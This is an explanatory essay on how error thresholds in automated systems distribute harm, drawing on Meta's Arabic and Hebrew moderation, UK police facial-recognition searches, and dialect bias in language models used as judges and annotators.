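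BSR found several instances of unintentional bias, in which policies and practices that looked neutral or existed for legal reasons affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It found no intentional bias in the company or among individual employees.

Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The Arabic classifier flagged posts for removal before anyone reported them, and it made mistakes. Hebrew posts were not exposed to those mistakes, but hostile ones stayed up unless a user, a moderator or some other system caught them. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and moderators in the weeks before the fighting.

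Both kinds of error could harm the same Palestinian, who could lose a harmless post in Arabic and also be the target of incitement in Hebrew that Meta left online. BSR also found mistakes that harmed Israelis, including incitement against them that stayed up and Israeli accounts that Meta wrongly restricted.

BSR thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, so the training data may have included too few examples of it, and the reviewers whose decisions supplied the training labels often lacked the necessary knowledge of the language and culture. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect, in which case human review would have repeated some of the classifiers' mistakes.

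Some of the bias came from Meta's rules. The company banned praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which drew on American terrorist designations. Since Hamas governs Gaza, Palestinians were more likely to break this rule when they discussed their own politics, and the penalties were especially severe. In another case, a contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Instagram and Facebook users then couldn't find posts under #AlAqsa, the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques.

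A wrongful removal could also harm the user beyond the loss of one post, because it could add a strike to their account. Strikes made the account harder to find or pushed its posts lower in other people's feeds, and they remained if the user didn't appeal. In the cost rule, this added harm raises cFP and calls for a higher threshold.

BSR published no error rates because the internal data weren't good enough for formal disclosure. It also had no figures on how often posts in each language broke the rules, so it couldn't say how much Meta should have removed. Its findings, which rest on internal data, individual cases and interviews, are good evidence that both kinds of mistake happened, but they don't measure how large the gap was.

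By September 2023, Meta (2023) regarded its work on a Hebrew hostile-speech classifier as complete. It had also considered building a classifier for particular Arabic dialects and planned to add software to recognise a post's dialect.

### From 80% to 25% in October 2023

On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked Israel, killing an estimated 1,200 people and taking about 240 hostages, and Israel began a military campaign in Gaza. In the first three days, Meta removed or covered about 795,000 posts in Arabic and Hebrew, according to the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI. The Wall Street Journal story *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), by Sam Schechner, Jeff Horwitz and a colleague, reported that Meta tightened its filters for Instagram comments twice, the second time only for the Palestinian territories.

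Senator Warren's office set out the newspaper's figures in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Meta normally hid a comment if its system was at least 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It halved this threshold to 40% in much of the Middle East, then lowered it to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. The 40% threshold applied in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt (Shtaya, 2023, *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism*). At 30% certainty, Meta would therefore hide a comment from a user in Ramallah but not one from a user in Tel Aviv or Beirut.

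Staff objected in an internal forum for Muslim employees. One wrote, "What we’re saying and what we’re doing seem completely opposed at the moment." According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta said it needed a lower threshold in the Palestinian territories to get the same results as elsewhere, because more comments from there broke its rules.

One possible defence of this under the cost rule is that the scores were calibrated before the attack and became too low when harmful comments grew more common without changing in style. If the odds that a comment was harmful had risen sixfold, a comment scoring 40% (odds of 2 to 3) would really have had an 80% chance of being harmful (odds of 4 to 1), so Meta would have been applying the same standard of evidence as before. For the 25% setting, the odds would have had to rise twelvefold. Outsiders can't check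 whether they rose this much because, as BSR had already found, there were no figures on how common violations were in each country.

By lowering the threshold in one region, Meta accepted more wrongful hiding of comments there so that readers everywhere would see a similar amount of abuse. If 1% of comments in one region are harmful and 5% in another, and the filter misses a fifth of them in both, then harmful comments that get through make up 0.2% of all comments in the first region and 1% in the second. Bringing the second figure down to 0.2% would mean missing only one harmful comment in 25. The threshold needed to do that would also hide more of the second region's harmless comments, so writers there would be treated less fairly than writers elsewhere.

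Meta deliberately applied a different rule to one territory, and being located there is a close proxy for being Palestinian. Its stated purpose was to reduce abuse, but anyone setting the threshold at 25% there could have foreseen that harmless comments from the territory would disappear more often.

In Hebrew the new threshold probably did less. Shtaya reports that Meta had admitted internally that it wasn't using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data. Lowering a threshold has no effect where the classifier isn't running. Ynetnews reports good results from the 40% setting in Israel, but given this gap, it isn't clear which comments Meta was counting.

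At a very low threshold, even a modest existing bias in a classifier can also be enough to get a comment hidden. The Palestinian flag emoji, for example, could work like the word "gay" in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data. Suppose a comment's other features suggest a 10% chance that it breaks the rules, or odds of 1 to 9. If the flag often appears in comments that celebrate killings, the classifier might triple these odds to 3 to 9, which gives a score of 25%. The filter would then hide the comment only in the Palestinian territories. Meta did hide some comments containing the flag, and a spokesman said this happened only in contexts that broke its rules, such as celebrating someone's death. Human Rights Watch reviewed a comment made up only of Palestinian flags, which had drawn a warning that it might be hurtful.

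Human Rights Watch documented more than 1,000 cases after October 7 in which Meta removed or otherwise suppressed peaceful content supporting Palestinians. In over 300 of them, users couldn't appeal. The cases are evidence of many mistakes but not of how often Meta made them, because the organisation had asked people to send in examples of censorship and didn't study posts that stayed up. The regional thresholds can't explain most of the cases, since most of the content was in English, it came from more than 60 countries, and Meta most often cited its ban on spam.

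### The Oversight Board's two cases

In the weeks after the attack, appeals to the Oversight Board about the Middle East and North Africa almost tripled. In December 2023 the Board decided two of them under a faster procedure. One concerned a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The other concerned a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta had removed both videos, and it restored them with warning screens only after the Board chose the cases.

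The decisions confirmed that Meta had lowered its thresholds for removing posts as well as for hiding comments. According to the Oversight Board, the change covered classifiers for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. It applied to posts from Israel and Gaza in every language, and Meta had not restored the old thresholds by December 11. The Board did not give figures for the thresholds.

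The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes how a classifier removed the first video for violating the rules on graphic content, and how Meta then automatically rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score. No person looked at the video at either stage. Such an appeal offers little protection, because a classifier that misreads a video once will probably misread it again. When Meta's staff later examined the video, they couldn't tell whether it showed internal organs, which the rules prohibited. They concluded that even if it did, Meta should have kept it up behind a warning, because the user had posted it to raise awareness.

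The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the mistake. But Meta said its classifiers had shown "a high confidence level" when they rejected the appeal, so the video might have been removed under the old threshold too. In that case the main fault was that the system couldn't identify why someone had posted the video. Meta's automated tools also seemed unable to apply a warning screen to such videos instead of removing them.

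According to the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, Meta at first banned all footage of identifiable victims at the moment they were attacked, even if people shared it to condemn the attackers. It stored copies of known videos and automatically removed matching posts. Families soon began sharing the footage to draw attention to the hostages. Around October 20, Meta started to allow this, but only from accounts on a list that guaranteed them extra human review, because it wasn't sure it had enough reviewers for everyone. Other users had to wait until November 16. The ban therefore also silenced Israelis, and it restricted ordinary users for longer than prominent ones.

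PBS's *Meta's oversight board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos* quotes Meta as saying it would take no further action because it had already restored both posts and the Board had made no recommendations.

### The case for caution in a crisis

The Board accepted that a company may temporarily restrict speech more heavily in an emergency, and it considered the original ban on hostage footage necessary and proportionate. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of captives, and there were grave concerns that footage of torture or executions would follow. These conditions raised cFN in the cost rule. Meta can reverse the deletion of a post, unlike an attack that the post helped to provoke.

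Reviewers are also scarce when they are most needed. Staff told BSR that cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days in May 2021, and that Meta had too few reviewers who spoke Arabic or Hebrew. If reviewers can check half of 2,000 flagged posts on a normal day, they can check only 5% of 20,000. Meta must then either act on the scores alone or leave most of the flagged posts up until someone can read them.

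Failing to remove hate speech can also seriously harm vulnerable groups. JURIST's *Oversight Board reverses Meta removal of two social media posts* (2023) reports that Amnesty International accused Meta of contributing to abuses against Tigrayans in Ethiopia by allowing hate speech against them. Rohingya refugees from Myanmar made a similar accusation when they sued the company in 2021. These are allegations, but they concern violence against minorities, which a company would ignore if it considered only wrongful removals.

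This is a good argument for temporarily lowering some thresholds, but not all of them. The Board said that safety was no reason to err on the side of removing graphic posts that raise awareness of possible war crimes. Journalists had little access to Gaza, so such videos were an important source of news, and removing them could keep people there from information they needed for their own safety. cFP had therefore risen for these posts as well. Restoring a video can also come too late, because news loses much of its value within days.

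Meta did make some mistakes less harmful to users by withholding strikes when its system automatically removed copies of known videos. The Board welcomed this but didn't think it was enough, because users still couldn't share the information. Meta (2024) also told BSR's readers that, to improve its reviewing after October 7, it had directed Arabic posts to more suitable reviewers and added moderation resources for Hebrew. Better reviewing can reduce both kinds of mistake, so protecting one group doesn't have to harm another.

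### Higher thresholds from January 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced a change in the opposite direction. Meta would stop using its filters to look for minor violations and would instead wait for users to report them. It would also require much higher confidence before removing anything. He said the trade-off was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent posts. Meta didn't say what the new thresholds would be. Raising a threshold from 80% to 90%, for instance, would mean treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a miss, instead of four times.

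Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that between one and two in ten removals in December 2024 had been mistakes. The company said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Meta achieved this partly by raising thresholds, but also by switching off some error-prone systems, improving others and adding checks before some removals.

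The number of mistakes can also fall because a company removes less. Meta took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier, and acted on 5.1 million for bullying, down from 7.9 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If a filter makes 15 mistakes in 100 removals and then removes half as many posts, it will make half as many mistakes without becoming more accurate. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a better measure, the share of removals that were correct, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. That is higher than the 80–90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, but the improvement is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

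Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) instead gives wrongful removals as a share of everything people posted, and puts that share at less than 0.1%. Both figures can be true, because most posts never come close to removal. But with hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions.

To estimate the cost of misses, Meta publishes prevalence, the share of what people see that breaks its rules. In early 2025 this rose slightly for bullying on Facebook, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The change was larger for violent and graphic content:

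| Period | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The figure roughly tripled, but the higher thresholds can't account for all of the increase. Wars and attacks produce more violent videos, and the measure has changed. Meta planned to start using AI to estimate prevalence in its 2026 reports. The estimates also depend on reviewers' labels, and the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025 after Meta changed how it trained its reviewers.

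### Who gained and who paid

The clearest gain went to people whose harmless posts Meta would otherwise have removed. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated filters make many mistakes, and pointed to reports that the filters had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. In the made-up example, raising the threshold from 1.5 back to 2.5 would save 1,359 of every 10,000 harmless posts in B, the group the filter treated worst, and 606 in A.

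As a result, people targeted by abusive posts are more likely to see them, and since Meta now waits for reports of minor violations, they may also have to report the posts themselves. Teenagers are an exception, because Meta still proactively hides bullying from them. The changes can both help and harm the same people. LGBTQ+ users, for example, may have fewer of their own posts removed, but Meta also relaxed its rules on speech about gender and sexual identity, so some attacks on them no longer count as violations. Prevalence excludes those attacks because it counts only content that the current rules prohibit.

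The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. According to AFP's *Watchdog* (2026), violent threats quadrupled, harassment more than doubled, and racist and gendered abuse also increased. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct hadn't risen during 2025.

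Both findings may be right, since abuse of 100 politicians could increase sharply without noticeably affecting an average over billions of posts. But a comparison of before and after can't show how much of the rise Meta's higher thresholds caused, because the political events of those months, including the start of Donald Trump's second term, may also have contributed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) was also a committed critic of the change, and had warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas. Its study is still a good reason to suspect that the higher thresholds harmed targets of abuse.

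For Palestinian users, even the direction of the change is uncertain. The reported 75% reduction covers only the United States, and a global average can hide poor accuracy for one group. Suppose 5% of Meta's removals affected one group and only 60% of those were correct. If about 93% of the other removals were correct, the overall figure would still be 91%. Paul (2024), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that internal documents contained a measure of precision for Arabic moderation but none for Hebrew, which would make it hard to compare the two. Meta said it had several ways to check its accuracy in Hebrew, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

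In November 2024 Meta introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators who are likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expected this to reduce errors but published no error rates. In the same update, the company dropped BSR's recommendation to track hate speech by the group it attacks, saying it lacked the resources and had other priorities. Its prevalence figures therefore combine antisemitic, anti-Arab and homophobic posts, so a decrease in one type could hide an increase in another.

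## Police face searches and the choice of threshold, 2022 to 2026

When British police have a picture of a suspect but no name, they can search the Police National Database. The picture may come from a security camera, a phone or a doorbell. Software compares the face with about 19 million photographs of people taken in police custody and returns the most similar ones. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. In 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold for these searches to reduce bias, and lowered it again a month later.

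### Why police want a low threshold

The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar the suspect's face is to the one in each custody photograph. It returns the photographs that score above the threshold, up to a maximum number. A trained operator compares these with the suspect's picture and passes any likely match to an investigating officer. The match is officially only a lead, and the officer is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

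If the suspect's picture is blurred or taken from an odd angle, even the right custody photograph may get a low score. A high threshold would leave it off the list, and the officers wouldn't know they had missed anyone. If a wrong face is on the list, the only harm seems to be the time an operator spends rejecting it. Anyone who sees the two mistakes this way should choose a low threshold, under the rule for weighing mistakes that applied to Meta's filters. But a similarity score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person, so we can't tell from the threshold alone how police weigh the mistakes.

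This reasoning also overlooks the risk to a person who is wrongly matched. If the operator doesn't reject the match, police may investigate someone whose only connection to the crime is looking like the suspect.

### The National Physical Laboratory's tests

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers, collected in 2022 from police cadets and agencies that supply actors and extras. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of women and men in each of three groups, Asian, Black and white.

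The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the database contained another photograph of the volunteer and 3,914 in which it didn't. Any face the software returned in the second group was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches in that group that returned at least one face above the threshold.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. A test that counted only correct matches would therefore have found almost no difference between groups. The differences appeared when the person wasn't in the database:

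| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person found, everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False positives, everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives, white | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
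| False positives, Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| False positives, Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, about one search in ten for a Black woman returned a wrong face, compared with one in 250 for a Black man and about one in 1,000 for a white woman. People under 42 also had more false positives than older people. The differences by race, by age and between Black women and Black men were all statistically significant.

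The false positive rate was roughly 100 times as high for Black women as for white women, but that ratio is much less certain than the existence of a gap. The rate for white volunteers, 0.04%, has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as expected if all their false positives came from one person. The rate for Black women is based on only 60 volunteers and has a standard error of 2.6 points.

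Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 shrinks the ratio between the false positive rates for Black and white volunteers from more than 100 to about 4, but widens the difference from 5 percentage points to 39. Raising it to 0.85 removes nearly all the false positives and still finds 97.4% of the people who are in the database. At 0.9 there are no false positives, but the software finds 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of white ones and 87% of Black ones. Police using that setting would be more likely to miss a Black suspect, and the victims would be worse off.

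### Who appears on the lists

A false positive directly harms someone in the database, usually of the same race and sex as the unknown suspect in the picture. The laboratory estimated the race and sex of the people who would be falsely matched at a threshold of 0.7 if the suspects in police searches had the same mix of race and sex as people arrested in England and Wales. The first column below shows that mix, calculated from the arrest figures the laboratory used.

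| | Share of searches | Share of wrong top matches |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

White men would still be the largest group among the wrong matches, because police search for them so often. The laboratory notes that the mix of suspects can affect the lists more than the software's bias does. But Asian men's share of the wrong matches would be almost four times their share of the searches, and Black women's share would be about nine times theirs.

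Real searches differ from the test in ways that could change these figures. The volunteers' pictures were mostly clear and well framed, unlike many security camera images. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If every photograph had the same independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 1% in the test would rise to about 65% with 19 million photographs. The actual increase is probably smaller, because some faces produce far more false matches than others.

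A larger database could also narrow the gap. If its photographs had the same mix of race and sex as the arrests, it would contain about 190,000 photographs of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. False positives would then increase faster for white men than for Black women. The tests are strong evidence that the software is biased, but they don't measure how large the gap is in practice.

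They don't explain the bias either. *Gender Shades* also found the worst results for darker-skinned women, but the programs it tested did a different task. Part of the problem may be the age of the software, FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5. The company Cognitec released it in 2020 and has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

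### A month at the higher threshold

The Home Office commissioned the tests in the winter of 2023. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software returned more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

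The public learned of this more than a year later from *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. They obtained council documents showing that the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, forces said that "a once effective tactic" had "returned results of limited benefit". The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use.

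The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, also learned of the bias late. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 5, 2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had heard about the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police.

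When the chiefs reversed their decision, they knew about the bias and had already used a setting that reduced it, so they could have foreseen the extra wrong matches for Black women.

### What the fall from 56% to 14% means

A "possible match" is any face above the threshold, including a wrong one, so the fall doesn't show how many suspects police failed to identify. Two made-up cases, each with 1,000 searches, fit the figures equally well:

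| | Few suspects in the database | Many suspects in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: lists with the right person | 99 | 495 |
| Low threshold: lists with only wrong people | 461 | 65 |
| High threshold: lists with the right person | 92 | 140 |
| High threshold: lists with only wrong people | 48 | 0 |
| Suspects lost by raising the threshold | 7 | 355 |

In both cases, the number of searches that return someone falls from 560 to 140. In the first, police miss seven suspects but avoid 413 useless lists. In the second, they miss most of the suspects they could have found.

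Scottish records suggest that the first case may be closer to the truth. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 positive matches or leads from Police Scotland's 3,813 searches of the database in 2023–24, a rate of 1.5%. If English forces had a similar rate, nearly all their lists at the lower threshold would have contained only the wrong people. However, Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* explains that many Scottish custody photographs are too poor for face matching, so other forces may find more of their suspects.

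The forces may still have been right that they lost useful leads. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 lost only 1.6% of the correct matches, but the test used good pictures. Blurred pictures tend to get lower scores, so the same change could lose many more matches. Police could find out by rerunning searches at both thresholds for old cases in which they later confirmed the suspect's identity.

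### Whether human checks remove the bias

One of the Home Office's arguments for the lower threshold is that the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below, where false positives also differ most between groups. A success rate that high is therefore also a reason to expect bias.

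The department mainly argues that an operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that police never act on the software's result alone. If these checks work, a wrong face on the list does little harm. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the council's documents.

But the laboratory tested only the software, so it has no figures on how well operators correct the bias. Their task is also difficult because the software has already picked out the faces that most resemble the suspect, and the wrong matches it scores highest may also look convincing to a person.

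In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published an inspection of how forces use these searches of existing pictures, officially called retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectorate's finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some also failed to look for enough supporting evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action.

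The inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred pictures and pictures showing several faces, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The people in those photographs can therefore still appear as possible suspects.

The lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak reassurance, since police forces don't always record their searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, points out that a person could become a suspect without any record of why. Wilding and Boffey add that nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a wrong match. The ICO found similar weaknesses when it audited five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance with data protection rules was worse for searches of existing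 pictures than for live cameras.

The inspection showed that the checks sometimes fail, though not that they usually do, and the number of searches makes even rare failures important. According to CaraComp, the inspectorate's figures show 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, leaving operators about 216,000 lists to check. That share is higher than the 56% recorded before the threshold rose in 2024. If both figures count the same thing, police had not gone back to a stricter setting.

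### The 2023 test of live cameras

Police also use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan people in a public place and compare their faces with a watchlist. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist in London, says cameras wrongly identified him and police detained him for 30 minutes, until he proved who he was.

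The laboratory tested the NEC software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2022. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Each company's scores have their own scale, so a threshold of 0.6 on NEC's software isn't necessarily looser than 0.8 on Cognitec's. In both tests, the difference between groups depended on the threshold.

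A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's software had a false positive rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white volunteers, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to test. When a system makes very few mistakes, a test with a few hundred volunteers can't show whether the mistakes fall mainly on one group. The gap could still be noticeable when a police force scans hundreds of thousands of people.

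A setting that produces few errors in a test may still perform poorly in use. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Replacement software and a proposed law

The Home Office has bought new software from the French company Idemia for a national face-matching service. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests, the software was highly accurate at some settings, with no significant difference between groups. In December 2025 the department planned to begin operational testing early the next year, and it told Wilding and Boffey that it expected the software to be in operation in 2026. By November 2026 the date had slipped, and the Home Office promised in *Stronger laws for police using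 facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using the software in 2027.

That announcement describes the new software as "without bias", a stronger claim than the earlier summary made. The summary said that suitable settings exist and that police can change the national settings later as a matter of operational policy. Police chiefs could lower the threshold again if forces complain of too few leads. Better software makes that less tempting, because it can find more suspects at a setting that produces few wrong matches.

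The announcement, published on November 4, also set out plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The government would require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, and create a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. A week later, the inspectorate also argued for legislation, since no single law covers these searches.

Neither proposal settles who would choose the threshold or whether police would have to publish it. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national operating standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. When he published the statement on November 17, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

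## Language models as judges and moderators, 2024 to 2026

Unlike face-matching software, which does one job, the same language model can rate a job applicant, answer a medical question and decide whether a post breaks a website's rules. If the model picked up a prejudice in training, that prejudice can affect all of these tasks, including ones nobody has tested it for.

### How training adds bias in two stages

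Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from the web. The model learns which words tend to appear together. If people often imitate a dialect to mock its speakers, for example, the model becomes more likely to predict insulting words wherever the dialect appears. Ordinary writing in the dialect could counteract this, but the training data may contain very little of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and attributes this partly to filters that remove a disproportionate amount of it.

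In the second stage, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. It usually learns scores that fit the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(rA − rB)))

where rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B. With equal scores, a person is as likely to prefer one as the other. If A leads by one point, the chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

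The people who compare answers influence the model much as annotators influence a filter. They usually reject openly racist answers, so their choices can remove some of the prejudice the model learned from the web. But they can also add prejudices of their own, for instance by preferring answers that sound like how they speak.

### The same message in two dialects

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to speakers of two dialects and judge their character. They gave language models tweets in African American English and the same tweets translated into standard English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without mentioning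 race.

They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence, such as 'A person who says "…" tends to be', and compared how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. For example, if "lazy" had a probability of 0.4% after the dialect version of a tweet and 0.2% after the standard version, the model associated the word twice as strongly with the dialect.

GPT-4 associated the dialect most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The models' judgements of dialect speakers were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

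The models were also less likely to associate dialect speakers with jobs. They linked the dialect least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, Hofmann and colleagues found that the models chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was described as guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with a dialect tweet and 22.8% with a standard English one.

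Dialect alone can change a model's verdict, but these percentages don't predict real sentences because no court decides cases this way. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and neither accounted for the results, so a general bias against non-standard writing is not enough to explain the stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5. They used ratings of how favourable each adjective was, on a scale from −2 to 2.

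| Average favourability | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for African Americans, asked openly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adjectives for speakers of the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The difference between the two rows grew from about 0.9 to 2.1, almost entirely because the open answers became more favorable. The small change in the second row was not statistically significant. Preference training therefore seems to have hidden the prejudice more than it removed it, although GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may have differed in other ways too. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to developers knowing to look for open racism but not for prejudice against a dialect. Larger models understood the dialect better but also showed more prejudice against its speakers.

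### Retests on newer models

Newer models show the same prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found in earlier ones. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from nine organisations. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of short texts, with each pair expressing the same meaning in the two dialects.

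| Question | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models that leaned the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The first result is the largest but also the easiest to defend. Many employers do consider the dialect unprofessional, so a model's output might just reflect that convention, even if it is unfair. That defence doesn't work for the results on intelligence or toxicity, since the two versions had the same content.

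Törnberg ran a separate experiment with biographical texts that differed only in the person's name. The models were 3 points more likely to call someone hireable if the name was typical of Black Americans, and 8 points more likely if it was Arab. But they still rated people with Black names as 6 points less self-disciplined. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" in a job application and compare the scores, whereas a test for dialect requires a careful translation. An audit that used only names and hiring would suggest that the models favour minority applicants.

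The experiment used few texts, and Törnberg applied the dialect's features systematically instead of collecting real speech. The Gemini models also refused some negative questions and gave usable answers in only 75–80% of cases. But every model leaned the same way on most questions, so switching to a competitor's model probably won't avoid the problem. If a company uses one of these models to label posts, the labels may also pass the bias on to a classifier trained on them, as human annotators' labels do.

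The way people use a model can increase its bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports larger differences when a model judged the two versions together than when it judged each separately. An employer who asks a model to choose between applicants is also asking it to compare them. Telling the model the name of the dialect increased the bias further, so a label that makes human annotators more lenient may have the opposite effect on a language model.

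The same study offers a remedy. The researchers treated the model's score for the standard English version as correct for both versions, then trained the model to reduce the difference. This worked, but it needs matched texts and protects only the dialects included in the training.

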